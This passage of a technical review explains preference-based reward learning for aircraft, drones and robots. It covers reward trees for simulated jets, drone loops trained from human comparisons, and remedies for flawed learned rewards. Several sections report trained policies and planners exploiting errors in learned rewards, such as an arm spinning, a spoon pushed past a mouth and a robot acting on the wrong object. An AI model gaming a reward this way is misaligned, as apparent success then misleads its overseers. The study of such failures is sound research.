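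Cilan and colleagues conclude that their programs "can match the quality of a professional pilot". They mention an evaluation by test pilots but give no ratings or comments from it. The published evidence consists of videos and graphs that compare the program's flight with the target. It includes no table of tracking errors and no comparison in which judges did not know who had flown. The pilots did not repeat each manoeuvre, so the gap between program and pilot cannot be compared with the normal variation between two flights by the same pilot. The graphs support the narrower claim that a program can closely follow a test pilot's trajectory in a simulator when it starts from conditions like those of its training.

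A second part of the study shows why imitating a pilot and flying well are different standards. The team noticed that the pilots' recordings consisted of simple patterns with some noise. In a loop, for example, the flight-path angle rises steadily while the roll angle stays at zero. They therefore wrote clean trajectories by hand and trained programs on those. The result was smoother, and the team considers it more precise than the real pilots' flying, but it also made the AI pilots seem less human. The team does not report asking pilots which version they would rather show a student.

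## Learning a scoring rule from comparisons of flights, 2017 to 2024

In preference learning, a judge compares many pairs of flights, and a program infers a reward function from those comparisons.

Bewley and colleagues cite research suggesting that comparing behaviours takes less mental effort than demonstrating them and may allow finer distinctions. Several experts can contribute without first agreeing on a marking scheme.

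Comparisons also avoid one difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. If a pilot watches recordings of the two invented level turns and picks A, the program learns as much about the reward weights as if the pilot had flown A. But it doesn't need a model of the jet to establish that B was possible, and it doesn't have to assume that the pilot flew A on purpose.

### From choices to probabilities

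Judges make mistakes, especially when two flights are nearly as good as each other. Most programs therefore treat each choice as a matter of probability, using a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(G_B − G_A)/β)).

G_A and G_B are the returns of flights A and B, and β, the temperature, sets how often the judge picks the worse flight. At a temperature of 1, the judge prefers B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent, if B's return is higher by 1. If B's return is higher by 3, the probability is 95 per cent.

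Under the first invented reward for the level turn, B scored 5.5 points more than A. A judge using that reward would choose B 99.6 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 73 per cent of the time, as before, at a temperature of 5.5.

The program is given the choices but not the returns, so it works backwards from the choices, adjusting the reward function to make them as probable as possible. It usually does this by minimising the sum of −log P over all the recorded choices. A choice with a modelled probability of 73 per cent adds 0.31 to this sum, and one with a probability of 27 per cent adds 1.31.

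The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so adding 100 points to every flight would not change the result. A program trained on comparisons can rank a trainee's flights, but someone still has to decide which ones pass.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined learning from comparisons with reinforcement learning in a loop that most later work has followed:

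1. The program acts in a simulator, using its current policy.
2. People compare pairs of short clips of its behaviour.
3. The program updates its reward function to fit all the choices so far.
4. It trains its policy on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats.

The repetition matters because comparisons of clumsy early attempts reveal little about what separates a good attempt from an excellent one. As the policy improves, the judge sees better attempts and can make finer distinctions. The judge can also correct a policy that has learned an undesirable way to score well.

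The experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Non-expert judges gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the program did. Christiano and colleagues trained new behaviours, including a backflip by a simulated robot, with about an hour of human time. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same backflip by hand. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant than the flip trained from comparisons. They were judging their own method, and on only one example. Still, elegance is hard to put into a formula but easy to see, and researchers have since tried the approach with human judges on drone aerobatics.

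### A reward that people can read

Researchers usually represent the learned reward as a neural network, so a flying instructor could not directly check why one turn scored higher than another. A weighted sum of quantities such as height error and lost speed is easy to read, but it cannot express a rule such as "distance matters, unless the jet is too low".

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) used a decision tree instead. Each leaf of this reward tree gives a score, whereas the leaves of the trees in the 1992 Cessna autopilots gave control actions. A person can follow the tests that led to each score.

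Bewley and Lecue tried the method on four standard test problems: balancing a pendulum, landing a simple spacecraft, driving a toy car to a goal, and crossing a maze to reach food while avoiding lava. Each experiment used 600 to 620 comparisons, about an hour of human time. When the choices came from a formula, the resulting programs did nearly as well as programs trained directly on that formula.

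The researchers then collected comparisons from 62 people, who judged a fixed set of recordings. Learning from these comparisons worked for the pendulum and the spacecraft but failed for the car and the maze. The car always started facing right, which made goals on that side easier to reach, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The tree therefore learned to penalise leaving a narrow corridor, and the car sometimes made no attempt to reach its goal. This kind of error is called causal confusion, and the 1992 autopilot's throttle rule was an early example.

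In another experiment, one person judged the spacecraft's attempts while it was learning. In the first run, Bewley and Lecue froze the reward after 100 attempts. The frozen reward gave a high score for being near the ground, whatever the vertical speed, so the spacecraft crashed. In the second run, they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, so the person had time to react to such behaviour. The new reward tree penalised fast descents, and the landings became softer.

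None of the trees learned from people contained a test on a control action. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, and pilots judging another pilot's handling might well care how the controls move.

### Three jet tasks and their artificial judges

Bewley, Lawry and Richards then applied reward trees to fast jets. Ian Henderson, an engineer at Thales, had written the first version of the simulator, and he and his colleague Rachel Craddock advised on the tasks. In each task, the program flies a jet relative to another aircraft or, for landing, to an ideal touchdown position, by sending demands for pitch, roll, yaw and thrust.

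The comparisons came from formulas, called oracles, rather than from pilots. The program scored both flights with a formula and marked the one with the higher score as preferred. The team spent several hours writing the three formulas and checking that they produced sensible flying. All three deduct points, in the simulator's own units.

| Task | What the jet has to do | What the oracle penalises |
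|---|---|---|
| Follow | Turn to join a jet flying straight and level in the opposite direction, and stay with it (20 steps) | Distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × difference in the direction of "up" |
| Chase | Pursue a jet that manoeuvres at random (20 steps) | Difference from an ideal distance of 20 + 10 × angle off the nose + 5 × bank + 100 if altitude is below 50 |
| Land | Approach a runway from a random height, attitude and sideways offset (up to 25 steps) | 15 terms, including sideways offset, rotation rates, g, thrust, climbing, and touching the ground before the runway |

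Closing speed is negative when the jets are getting closer, so the Follow formula gives a small bonus for approaching. In Chase, a jet that is upright, pointing straight at its target and 30 units away scores −10 for that step. If it is also below the altitude floor, it scores −110.

With oracles, the team could run far more experiments than pilots would have had time for. They could also measure exactly how much of the judge's scoring rule the program had recovered, which is impossible when the judge is a pilot whose rule is unknown.

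The program could build its rules from 30 features, which the team chose with engineers experienced in aerospace simulation and control. The features include distance, altitude, bank, g, thrust, rotation rates and differences between the two jets. Every quantity in the three formulas is on the list, so the program only had to pick out the right ones, four of the 30 for Chase. A real pilot might judge by something that is not on the list.

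### How the program grows a tree

The method has four stages. It begins by giving each whole flight an estimated return. If g_i is the estimate for flight i, the program finds the values that minimise

sum of −log[1/(1 + e^(g_i − g_j))]

over all the comparisons in which the judge preferred flight j to flight i. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1. With 200 flights there are 19,900 possible pairs, and 1,000 comparisons cover about 5 per cent of them. On average, each flight takes part in ten comparisons. That is enough to rank the flights because the comparisons link them: if B beat A and C beat B, C probably deserves a higher estimate than A.

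The program must then divide each flight's return among its timesteps. It gives every step an equal share, and the score of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall into it. Suppose a 20-step flight has an estimated return of 20, so that each step is worth 1.0, and another has a return of −10, so that each step is worth −0.5. If a leaf contains four steps from the better flight and two from the worse one, its score is

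(4 × 1.0 + 2 × (−0.5))/6 = 0.5.

In practice, the program shifts the estimates so that they all have the same sign. Adding 0.5 to every step's estimate in this example would make the leaf's score 1.0 without changing how the leaves rank. The choice of sign matters in Land, where a successful approach ends the flight early. With positive scores, the jet could raise its total by delaying the landing, so the team used negative scores in Land and positive ones in Follow and Chase.

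Assigning credit in equal shares is crude, because one terrible second lowers the value of every other second in the flight. The method relies on averaging across flights to correct this. Ordinary states occur in both good and bad flights, so their scores end up in the middle, while terrible states occur only in bad flights and score low. Averaging also gives a high score to anything that usually accompanies good flying, whether or not the judge cares about it. Bewley and colleagues nevertheless found this method more robust than several more complex ones.

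The third stage grows the tree. The program starts with a single leaf and tests every rule that would split it, such as "is altitude at least 50?". In Chase, 200 flights of 20 steps provide 4,000 timesteps, so there could be nearly 4,000 thresholds for each of the 30 features, or about 120,000 candidates for the first rule. The program recalculates the leaf scores for each candidate and keeps the rule that results in the fewest wrongly predicted comparisons. It repeats this until no single rule reduces that number or the tree has 100 leaves.

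Bewley and Lecue's earlier program instead chose the rule that made the values within each leaf most alike, as the CART trees in Camacho's F-16 clone did. This is much faster to compute, but a rule can make the values more alike without predicting the judge's choices any better.

Finally, the program prunes the tree by removing rules one at a time, starting with the least useful. It keeps the version with the lowest sum of prediction error and a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. If the error is the share of comparisons predicted wrongly, as in the study's plots, an extra leaf is kept only if it corrects at least five comparisons in 1,000. Most of the resulting trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read.

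### Flying by the tree

The tree only scores flights, so the program also needs a way to choose actions. The team used a planner called PETS, which uses a learned model of the jet to predict the effects of possible actions. The model consists of five neural networks trained to predict the next state from the current state and action.

At each step, the planner generates 20 random sequences of ten future commands. The networks predict where each sequence would take the jet, and the tree scores the predictions. The planner then shifts its random choices towards the five best sequences and generates another 20. After ten rounds, it sends only the first command to the jet, then plans again from the new state.

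After each flight, the judge compared it with about five randomly chosen earlier flights, and the program grew a new tree from all the comparisons so far. An older version had kept adding to the existing tree, but it tended to keep poor rules learned at the start of training.

Changing the reward doesn't change how the jet responds to its controls, so the team could train the model's five networks beforehand and leave them unchanged. *Reward Learning with Trees* reports that soft actor-critic, a common method that learns a policy by trial and error without planning, needed about 50,000 flights to do as well on the Follow task as PETS did in 200. That took nine hours of computing instead of an hour or less, and a human judge would spend most of those nine hours waiting for the next pair of flights.

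The model was trained on 100,000 steps of random control movements. At roughly one step a second, that is about 28 hours of random flying, which nobody would attempt in a real jet. A real application would therefore have to start from recorded flights or a trusted simulation.

### Trees against neural networks

The main experiments used 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights and repeated each training run ten times. The team tested trees grown by the new rule against trees grown by the older rule and against neural networks, using the same planner and the same method of collecting comparisons for all three.

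The main measure was regret. It is the return lost by using the learned reward instead of the oracle's formula, as a fraction of the return lost by flying at random:

regret = (oracle-trained return − learned return)/(oracle-trained return − random return),

where the oracle's formula calculates all three returns. If a jet that plans directly with the formula averages −200, random flying averages −1,200 and a jet using the tree averages −240, the regret is 40/1,000, or 0.04.

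The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the lowest (best) in brackets, from Bewley and colleagues.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new rule | Tree, older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

On every task, the neural networks had the lowest median regret, and the new rule for growing trees did better than the older one. Using a readable reward therefore increased regret only slightly in Chase and Land, but more in Follow. Because random flying is such a low standard, even flying with a regret of 0.04 could include faults that an instructor would notice.

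A negative regret means the jet scored better on the oracle's formula than a jet that used the formula directly. This is possible because the planner looks only ten steps ahead and tries a limited number of sequences. A learned reward may guide the planner more clearly, for example by rewarding a jet for closing on its target.

Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees do relatively better when the true scoring rule is more complicated. The Follow formula is a plain weighted sum, and a tree can only approximate its steady slope with flat steps. The other two formulas contain sudden penalties, which suit a tree's yes-or-no tests. Bewley and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only three tasks.

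On Follow and Land, the new trees predicted the oracle's choices more accurately than the neural networks did, but the jets that used the trees had higher regret. As with Camacho's clones, a good fit to the recordings did not guarantee good flying, because a reward can rank past flights correctly and still guide a planner poorly in situations that fall between those flights.

In Follow, the plotted flights looked better than the regret figures might suggest. With the best new tree, the jet made a single banked turn and straightened up, flying almost the same path as it did with a neural network. With the older rule, the jet sometimes failed to reach its position or to level its wings. In Land, the jet using the new tree descended gradually with its nose nearly level, though its bank angle varied more than under the oracle.

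### Fewer comparisons and wrong answers

Real judges would have less time and be less consistent than a formula. The team therefore cut the number of comparisons or flights to a quarter. In separate tests, they made the oracle err or give more weight to the end of a flight than the beginning. They ran each case five times.

Neither trees nor neural networks performed much worse with a quarter of the data. Performance held up until about 20 per cent of the oracle's answers were wrong. In most of the harder conditions, performance declined slightly less for trees than for neural networks.

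The 20 per cent figure is encouraging, but it applies to only one kind of error. The team produced the wrong answers by raising the temperature in the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of them involved pairs of nearly equal flights, where a mistake matters little. The errors were also random, so they tended to cancel out. A pilot who always overrates tight turns would bias the reward in one direction.

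Whether comparisons save a pilot's time depends on how the program displays the flights. Watching 1,000 pairs of 20-second flights one after another would take about 11 hours, and 250 pairs nearly three. Flying 200 demonstrations of the same length would take just over an hour, not counting preparation. The subjects in Bewley and Lecue's simpler tasks needed about six seconds per comparison. A pilot could approach that pace with sped-up replays or plots of the flight path, but might then miss the details of handling the program is supposed to learn.

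### Reading the Chase tree

The best Chase tree had 17 leaves and used all four features in the oracle's formula, mostly in the right direction. For example, pointing closer to the target led to leaves with higher scores. The tree's step-by-step scores correlated with the oracle's at 0.90.

The tree also captured the altitude floor of 50, but not the ideal distance of 20. The smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so its distance rules treated a jet 40 units from its target the same as one about to hit it. The team suggests that the flights provided too few comparisons to reveal the difference, and that the program might do better if it chose informative pairs instead of random ones. Bewley and Lecue's earlier program had chosen informative pairs.

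*Reward Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a conference abstract (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2023), gives the scores for a six-leaf tree with the same thresholds, which is apparently the top of the 17-leaf tree.

| Distance to target | Altitude | Score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 43.3 | At least 50.2 | 3.17 |
| Below 43.3 | Below 50.2 | 0.94 |
| 43.3 to 73.0 | At least 50.0 | 2.47 |
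| 73.0 to 95.4 | At least 50.0 | 2.22 |
| 43.3 to 95.4 | Below 50.0 | 0.76 |
| At least 95.4 | Any | 1.72 |

Most of this is sensible, as it favors being closer to the target and penalizes flying below the floor. But a jet more than 95.4 units from its target gets 1.72 at any altitude, so it isn't penalized for flying below the floor. The 17-leaf tree seems to have a similar flaw. One of its leaves mixes ordinary steps with several that the oracle scored very low, and Bewley and colleagues suggest splitting that leaf at the altitude floor.

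The table also shows that the learned rule penalises flying below the floor but does not rule it out. Suppose the jet is between 43.3 and 73 units from its target. One step below the floor loses it 2.47 − 0.76 = 1.71 points, while each extra step within 43.3 units gains it 0.70. Dipping below the floor for one step therefore raises the jet's total score if it gets within 43.3 units three steps sooner. Under the oracle's formula, the dip loses 100 points and moving from 60 units away to 40 gains 20 a step, so the jet would have to get there more than five steps sooner. When the team flew 500 Chase flights with the 17-leaf tree, eight (1.6 per cent) went below the floor, or about one for every 21 minutes in the air.

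Because the tree is readable, the team could trace its scores to the data behind them. The low score for flying close to the target but under the floor came from 30 timesteps in only four flights. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that had entered this leaf and one that had entered the neighbouring leaf above the floor, the oracle preferred the second flight. Another leaf gave a high score to being more than 73 units away because its single timestep came from the eighth-best of the 200 flights, which had a good return.

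The tree also used features that the oracle ignored. For example, one rule lowered the score when the distance to the target was growing. This is causal confusion, but it may have helped, since a jet that is falling behind will soon be too far away. This tree had a regret of −0.011, as shown in the table of results.

The team used the same tree to explain the score of a single flight. In one Chase flight, the score rose over the first 16 steps as the jet closed to between 43.3 and 73 units, then dropped sharply when it sank below the floor. The program could print this as a short list of the rules that applied at each moment. A trainee could learn more from such a list than from a total score. An engineer can read the reward to see where to look for problems, but this does not by itself verify how a jet will fly.

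### What the experiment left out

*Reward Learning with Trees* reports the same aircraft experiments and regret figures as the 2023 study, so the two count as one set of evidence. It makes "no claim of realism" for the simulator, which models gravity and air resistance in simplified form.

The program made a new decision about once a second. An F-16 can roll through much more than 80 degrees in that time, so the program could not have learned when to start pulling back on the stick as the jet banks, or how to ease the stick at the end of the roll. The tasks therefore test where the jet goes and roughly how it is banked, but leave out much of handling in the strict sense.

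The oracles also suited the method unusually well because they added up a score for each step, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and used only features on the program's list. The experiments show that a tree can recover much of such a rule from 1,000 comparisons, but they cannot show that pilots judge by a rule of this form or that a tree learned from pilots' comparisons would be as small.

Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that the next step is to use real experts' preferences. They propose learning a separate tree for each pilot to show where pilots disagree and where one pilot's judgements are inconsistent. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work.

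### Trees with soft branches

The Bristol method chooses its rules one at a time and never revises them together, because the usual training methods for neural networks can't adjust yes-or-no tests. Moving a threshold slightly often changes no predictions. Kalra and Brown replaced these tests with gradual ones in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), which they presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024.

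In its simplest form, each branching point in their tree sends a state x to the left with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(w·x + b))),

where w is a list of weights, one for each input, b is a constant, and k sets how sharp the division is. The reward is the average of the leaf scores, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. Since every part of this changes smoothly, the program can adjust all the weights and leaf scores at once to fit the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

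In a tree with one branching point and two leaves that score 1 and 0, a state that goes to the first leaf with probability 0.8 has a soft reward of 0.8. If a small change lowers that probability to 0.6, the reward also falls to 0.6, and a program in training can detect that it is moving the wrong way. A "hard" version of the tree uses only the most likely leaf and gives 1 in both cases. Kalra and Brown found that soft rewards give the policy more guidance, but only a hard reward can be traced to a single path through the tree.

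They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, on mazes made of images, and on two Atari games. In the pole task, a formula ranked recordings higher if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The recordings came from random control movements, and the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track. The resulting tree, with three branching points and four leaves, rewarded an upright pole but had no clear rule about the cart's position.

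A policy trained on this reward performed about as well as one trained on a neural network's reward, as long as the cart started near the centre, so its success would have hidden the missing rule. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, and they could see the problem in plots of the tree's branching probabilities before training any policy. The Chase tree similarly lacked a distance rule. In both cases, the researchers could recognise the gap because they had written the judge's formula themselves.

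Kalra and Brown object that the Bristol method must regrow its tree at every update and needs hand-designed features, which makes it impractical for images. Their own trees can learn directly from pixels, but each branch weighs all its inputs together. That is manageable for a cart and pole, which four numbers can describe, but a jet described by the 30 Bristol features would need 30 weights at every branch. Bewley and colleagues had avoided such trees because rules that combine many features are much harder to interpret. For scoring a trainee's turn, a rule such as "altitude below 50" has the advantage that an instructor can read it and disagree with it.

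## Comparisons made by real people, and what they miss

The closest test so far of learning aerobatics from a human judge used a small four-rotor drone. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught it to fly continuous vertical loops, or "powerloops". They trained every policy in a simulator, then flew the policies on a real drone.

### Five reward models instead of one

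Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap between two returns affects the predicted choice. The Zurich method, called Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), also takes account of how sure the program is of each return. It trains five neural networks on the same comparisons. At each instant, the average of their five scores is the reward, and the spread (standard deviation) of the scores is a measure of doubt. For a whole clip, μ is the sum of the averages and σ² is the sum of the squared spreads. The predicted choice is then

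P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Suppose A's estimated return is 2 points higher than B's. If σ is 1 for both clips, the program expects the judge to pick A 92 per cent of the time. If σ is 3 for both, it expects only 68 per cent. Bradley-Terry with a temperature of 1 gives 88 per cent in both cases.

Training also pulls the average spread towards a fixed value, so the spread shows which of the program's reward estimates are more certain than others, but it is a poor guide to how wrong the reward is overall.

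The program also uses the networks' disagreement to choose half of the pairs it shows the judge, and it picks the other half at random. During training, it adds a random bonus to the reward, larger where the networks disagree, so that the drone tries manoeuvres of uncertain value. As new labels arrive, the program resets whichever network predicts them worst.

The team first tested the method with synthetic labels from a hand-written reward formula, which gives points for speed around a target circle and deducts them for leaving the circle's vertical plane and for jerky commands. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of each policy's score on this formula over three training runs.

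| Training method | Return | Share of first row |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, used directly | 432 ± 191 | 100% |
| Standard preference learning | 239 ± 158 | 55.2% |
| With the new probability formula | 281 ± 187 | 65% |
| With the formula and the bonus | 154 ± 174 | 36% |
| With formula, bonus and resets (REC) | 382 ± 81 | 88.4% |

REC did much better than the standard method on average, but each was run only three times and the results varied so much between runs that part of the gap could be luck. The team credits the formula and the bonus with the largest gains. That fits their results on a simulated walking robot better than those on the drone, where the score fell when they added the bonus and recovered only with the resets.

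One person then made the comparisons in place of the formula. They watched pairs of 1.25-second clips, and if they answered "I can't tell", the program replaced the pair. Collecting 1,000 usable labels took 1,064 comparisons, and the whole process, including training, lasted 4 hours 43 minutes. The same person chose which saved version of the policy to fly.

That policy flew the powerloop on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. It sent thrust and rotation-rate commands 50 times a second, so it controlled the manoeuvre's timing much more finely than the simulated Bristol jets, which made one decision a second. The policies trained on the hand-written reward and on synthetic labels also flew the manoeuvre. The flights therefore show that one person's comparisons are enough to train a real aerobatic manoeuvre, but not that they produce better flying than a formula. The drone also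 flew a vertical figure of eight that the team had trained with human comparisons, without writing a reward for it.

### What 60.7 per cent agreement means

The annotator called 76 of the 1,000 pairs ties. In 561 of the other 924 pairs (60.7 per cent), the annotator preferred the clip with the higher score under the hand-written reward. Choosing at random would match the reward about 50 per cent of the time.

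The annotator had written the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the gap. Merk and colleagues conclude that observers judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and how it looks, and that this is hard to capture with a formula that scores each instant separately. This is good evidence that people can write a sensible reward and still disagree with it when they watch the flights.

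The 60.7 per cent agreement between the annotator and the formula does not show that the annotator was the better judge, or even a consistent one. Someone who followed the formula on 21 per cent of the pairs and guessed on the rest would agree with it about as often. Showing the annotator the same pairs twice would help to distinguish guessing from a real difference in taste. The choice of pairs may also have lowered the figure, since pairs on which the networks disagree are likely to be close calls, and the formula ranks one clip higher however small the difference. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell from the figure whether a second person would have chosen the same clips.

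Agreement varies widely between tasks. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used crowd workers' comparisons, which matched the benchmark's own reward on 73 per cent of pairs for a simulated runner and 64 per cent for a simulated hopper. When Bakshi and Bose themselves compared clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing the true scores, each matched the true ranking on about 98 per cent of the pairs they could decide. It is easier to see whether a drawer is open than to judge whether a loop was well flown.

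A percentage of untied pairs also hides how often the judge could not choose. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score that counts ties:

agreement = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person's judgment agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The score runs from −1 to 1. The Zurich counts give (561 − 363)/√(924 × 1,000), or 0.21.

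Engineers can use this score to improve a written reward before training on it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 specialists to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on rewards from the six who saw the score landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not see it. The groups were tiny and their results varied a great deal. The specialists who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of rewards for a racing simulator, reports that the score reliably predicted which trained policies people would prefer only above a certain number of labelled comparisons.

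### What the judge cannot see

Merk and colleagues point out that a person watching a drone sees the shape of its path but not its rotation rates or energy use. A person watching a jet also can't see the structural load. A level turn takes 5.8 g at 80 degrees of bank and 7.2 g at 82 degrees, but a viewer would struggle to tell the two apart. Judgements also depend on where the camera is, because a loop that looks round from the side may drift towards or away from the viewer.

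The Zurich team proposes several camera angles and a display of control activity, but has not tested either. An instructor could compare flights by their g traces and stick movements, though reading these would take longer than watching a clip.

Sometimes a judge relies on information that is missing from the program's data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. When the data included everything that affected the judgements, the resulting policy succeeded in 97 per cent of trials. Without data on where the food was, it succeeded in 4 per cent, because it brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent without the food data, so the missing data had damaged the learned reward rather than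 the robot's ability to act. The same problem could arise if a pilot judged a turn partly by buffet, the shaking that warns of a stall, and the flight log did not record it.

### When experts disagree

Bewley and colleagues expect pilots to agree that chasing another jet involves a trade-off between quick response and smooth flight, but to disagree about what those terms mean and how much each matters.

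Simply pooling several pilots' comparisons can erase their disagreement. Suppose one pilot prefers a quick turn to a smooth one nine times out of ten, and another prefers it once in ten. Together they choose each turn half the time, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both turns the same return, even though each pilot has a clear preference.

Training a separate reward for each pilot avoids this, but each pilot must then supply enough comparisons alone. The evidence that it would work comes from the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models on preferences for different driving styles and obtained policies that drove differently. The styles were more distinct when they trained the models to maximise a smooth version of the agreement score. Under the usual training method, one answer that strongly contradicts the model can add a very large penalty, whereas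 the agreement score caps the penalty for any pair. The cap should make occasional mistakes less harmful, but it would not correct for a pilot's consistent bias.

### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues removed human error by using a formula to label 52,326 comparisons for each task. The program could observe every variable in the formula. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons very well, but most of the policies trained on them failed.

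| Simulated task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the first task, the arm folded up and spun. In the recorded attempts, joint speed was slightly associated with success, so the program gave it a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in the recordings, so even the small weight produced a large reward. The learned reward gave 45 points to the spinning arm and only 3 to a policy that reached the target. Unlike the 1992 clone with the reversed throttle rule, which only copied actions, this program searched for ways to increase the misleading quantity.

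For the feeding robot, let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it. The reward should have been −|x|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth, but the program learned something like −x. The two rank attempts identically as long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth, and few recorded attempts went behind the person's head, so the comparisons could not easily separate them. The program moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head because its learned reward kept rising in that direction.

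Comparisons are likely to miss dangerous states that flights rarely enter. The main Bristol experiments used 200 flights. If one flight in 1,000 enters a particular dangerous state, a set of that size has only an 18 per cent chance of including it. If no clip shows the state, even a perfect judge cannot warn against it.

More comparisons of the same kind barely improved the itch-scratching robot, whose success rate was zero with 780 comparisons and 1 per cent with 52,326. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching arm, but not the feeding robot, whose misleading quantity was relevant. Giving the reward model a hand-written signal indicating whether a proper scratch had just happened was much more effective. The model already had all the measurements needed to work this out but had not learned to combine them.

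Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten attempts by the latest policy, labelled comparisons among them and with older attempts, and trained further. The policies remained poor. This result conflicts with Bewley and Lecue's earlier spacecraft experiment, in which spreading a person's answers over more of the training led to softer landings. New comparisons can expose a fault, but training on them does not necessarily correct it.

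### How a search finds the reward's mistakes

Bakshi and Bose measured the effects of optimizing a learned reward more strongly. They used a planner rather than a trained policy, and the planner predicted the effects of its actions with the true simulator, so that errors in the reward could not be confused with errors in a model of the robot.

The planner started from a policy cloned from ten scripted demonstrations, which opened the drawer in all ten test runs. At each step it made 256 noisy variations of the cloned policy's plan, scored them with the learned reward, and weighted each in proportion to e^(score/λ). It carried out the first action of the weighted average and then planned again. A lower λ favours high-scoring plans more strongly. A plan that scores 0.05 points more than another gets about 2 per cent more weight at λ = 3, but 148 times as much at λ = 0.01.

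One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips to train the reward. The drawer opened in all 20 runs with gentle search (λ = 3), but in none of the 20 runs at each setting of 0.1 or below, where the search was harder. In those runs, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Hard search with the true reward opened the drawer every time and scored higher than the clone, so the learned reward caused the failures.

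A simple bound explains why harder search is riskier:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ·s.

Here σ is the spread of the reward's errors across the candidate plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights those plans. If it gives equal weight to the best k of N plans and none to the rest, s = √(N/k − 1). Averaging the best 64 of 256 plans gives s = 1.7, while taking only the best one gives s = 16. If σ is 1 point, the predicted gain could therefore be wrong by up to 1.7 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

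The person's answers were nearly all correct, but they could not choose in 55 of the 300 pairs. When a formula ordered all 300 pairs correctly, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When the formula correctly ordered only the 245 pairs the person had decided, hard search never opened the drawer. Dropping 55 random pairs instead did not cause this failure. The planner needed the order of nearly equal attempts, which a person may be unable to supply. Discarding the "can't tell" answers, as the Zurich team did, keeps the labels clean but also loses these close pairs.

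Testing the reward on other recorded clips did not reveal how poorly it scored the planner's candidate plans. A reward trained on 500 synthetic labels predicted 88 per cent of new comparisons correctly, but its scores for those plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores.

Trained policies can exploit rewards too, even while they appear to improve. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy learned to open a drawer using a reward model that scores camera images. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but training also made it more likely to act on the wrong object, and the same happened on a physical robot. The remedy was to rescore each attempt on images with any objects the instruction didn't name put back in place, so that moving them no longer earned reward.

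### Remedies and how well they worked

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common defence of lowering the reward where the estimate is least trustworthy. A program can do this by averaging the estimates of several reward models and subtracting their spread. The Zurich program instead adds a bonus where the models disagree, which makes sense while a person is still judging the results but would be risky without one.

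Bakshi and Bose tested several defences with hard search. The table gives the number of runs in which the drawer opened.

| Defence | Reward from 500 synthetic labels | Reward from 300 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average of five reward models minus their spread | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Search limited by a check on 100 pairs of the planner's plans | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
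| Half of the labels spent on the planner's own attempts | 8 of 10 | Not tested |

Subtracting the spread between the five models' predictions failed with human labels because the models had been trained on the same comparisons and had errors in common. Across the experiments, their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. This also limits active queries, in which the program picks the pairs on which the models disagree most, because it will not pick pairs that all the models get wrong in the same way.

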